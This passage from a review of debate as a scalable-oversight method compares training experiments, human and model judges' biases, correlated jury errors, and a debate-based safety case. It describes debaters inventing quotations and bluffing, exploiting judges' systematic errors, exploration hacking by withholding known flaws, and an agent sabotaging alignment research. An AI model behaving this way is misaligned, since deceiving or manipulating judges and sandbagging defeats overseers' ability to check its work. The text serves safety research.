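| Effect on answers | Better, and stayed better | Better | Usually better with a critic |
| Effect of training the critic | Seemed essential | Taught it to make false objections | Negligible |

Several differences in design could explain why one judge held up and the other didn't. Wells and colleagues blame their rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. But the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues had the same two rules, so they can't be the whole explanation. The quality of the judge probably matters more, since Bob began to bluff in much the same way when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. Length may matter too, since Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens, or several hundred words, per speech.

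Kenton and colleagues add that the other team's model had nearly mastered its math problems before training, which may be why that team restricted the model's reasoning. Such a model has less to learn about mathematics, but as a critic it can still learn a lot about persuasion.

The conflicting results on training the critic are harder to reconcile. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with fixed weights was no better than none, whereas Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic provided nearly all the benefit. The most plausible reason is that Arcadia Alignment's method picks the best of ten or twenty attempts at each question, so nothing learned on one question carries over to the next. In reinforcement learning, Alice can find a trick that gets past a fixed critic and reuse it on every problem, so the critic has to keep learning. Arcadia Alignment accepts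 that its method would miss such tricks. It also tested only 28 questions in its main analysis, ran the debaters without private reasoning, and could not rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* revisits the 2018 game in which a judge sees only a few pixels of a picture. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate stayed level. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's own verdicts on random selections of pixels. The opponent in debate seemed mainly to prevent judge hacking, without giving the judge the extra power expected from the complexity theorems. When the judge trained on the agents' latest moves, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

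Debate would still be useful in that case, because retraining the judge requires correct labels, and an overseer has few of them for work that is too hard to check.

### The mistakes that judges share

The judges in all of these training experiments were models, but human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how verdicts change when one debater exploits them. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, add fallacies, or build them around an early piece of evidence. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The sample was too small to show an effect for any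 one of the four tactics.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six models and pushed none the other way. The measured effect is therefore larger than an average attempt at manipulation would produce, but training also selects for successful manipulation, over many more attempts. But only one side used the tactics. Two trained debaters might both use them, which could cancel out some of the effect.

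Asking more people removes only their random errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) sets the harder requirement that a protocol should also be safe when people are consistently wrong about certain questions. Voudouris, Witte and Akata took up this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues describe their theoretical result as showing that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

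The danger is greatest in a recursive debate, where the debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim for a human judge to decide. Suppose judges get 99 per cent of such claims right, and a dishonest debater can rest the case on any one of 1,000 false claims. If judges' errors are spread at random over the claims, the debater almost certainly has at least one that judges will wrongly accept. A test on typical claims would score the judge at 99 per cent and would not reveal the problem. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that judges must be reliable on every claim a dishonest debater could steer them to.

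They suggest that juries might help if the jurors are different enough to make different mistakes. This is a demanding condition for model judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors drawn from a single Qwen3 model, and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

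$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.95, seven judges are equivalent to barely more than one independent judge. At 0.7, they are equivalent to about 1.3. Juries that mixed different families of models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Training makes this problem more serious because it rewards a system that must persuade a jury for finding the mistakes most jurors share.

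### From a good game to an honest system

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, whose lead author is Marie Davidsen Buhl, concerns an AI agent that does alignment research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent is not extremely superhuman. The argument that debate training makes it safe rests on four claims:

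1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays about as honest once the company starts using it.
4. The company can tolerate a few mistakes.

Training may stop improving the agent before it plays well. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by having Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob's progress faded after about a quarter of the training and Alice's after about 40 per cent, and the two did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies. They had stopped improving, but may not have found the best strategies. In a separate test, Bob trained on the correct answers and learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth.

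An agent could also hold back on purpose. Suppose Bob sees a flaw in Alice's work and keeps quiet. Pointing it out would earn a higher reward, but training can reinforce that behaviour only if Bob tries it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say that the safety case needs a solution to it.

Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of whether training can overcome bad intentions by telling the model, Alice, to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. But the model must have given enough correct answers for training to reinforce them. A system with its own settled aim might avoid correct answers more carefully than one following a prompt.

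The link between winning and honesty depends on the judge, human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. The training experiments complicate this further because one model plays both roles. With a weak judge, the model that learned to solve problems correctly as Alice also learned to invent quotations as Bob. A company would use the model as Alice, but nobody has shown that what it learned as Bob doesn't affect its behavior in that role. Rewards that look right in theory may also fail in practice. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train models in prover-estimator debate and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

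Buhl and colleagues propose keeping the agent honest during deployment by continuing to train it on the work it is doing. An agent that started to cheat would lose reward, and training would correct it. This would also help if the agent had learned a different aim in training and began to act on it only later. If training never stops and no single action can do much harm, the correction may come soon enough.

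This reasoning works only where a single mistake does little harm. Buhl and colleagues think that internal research qualifies, provided the company secures the agent's environment. If one report in a thousand is dishonest, later experiments will probably expose most of the damage. The same error rate would be far too high if a single false report could persuade the company to release a dangerous system.
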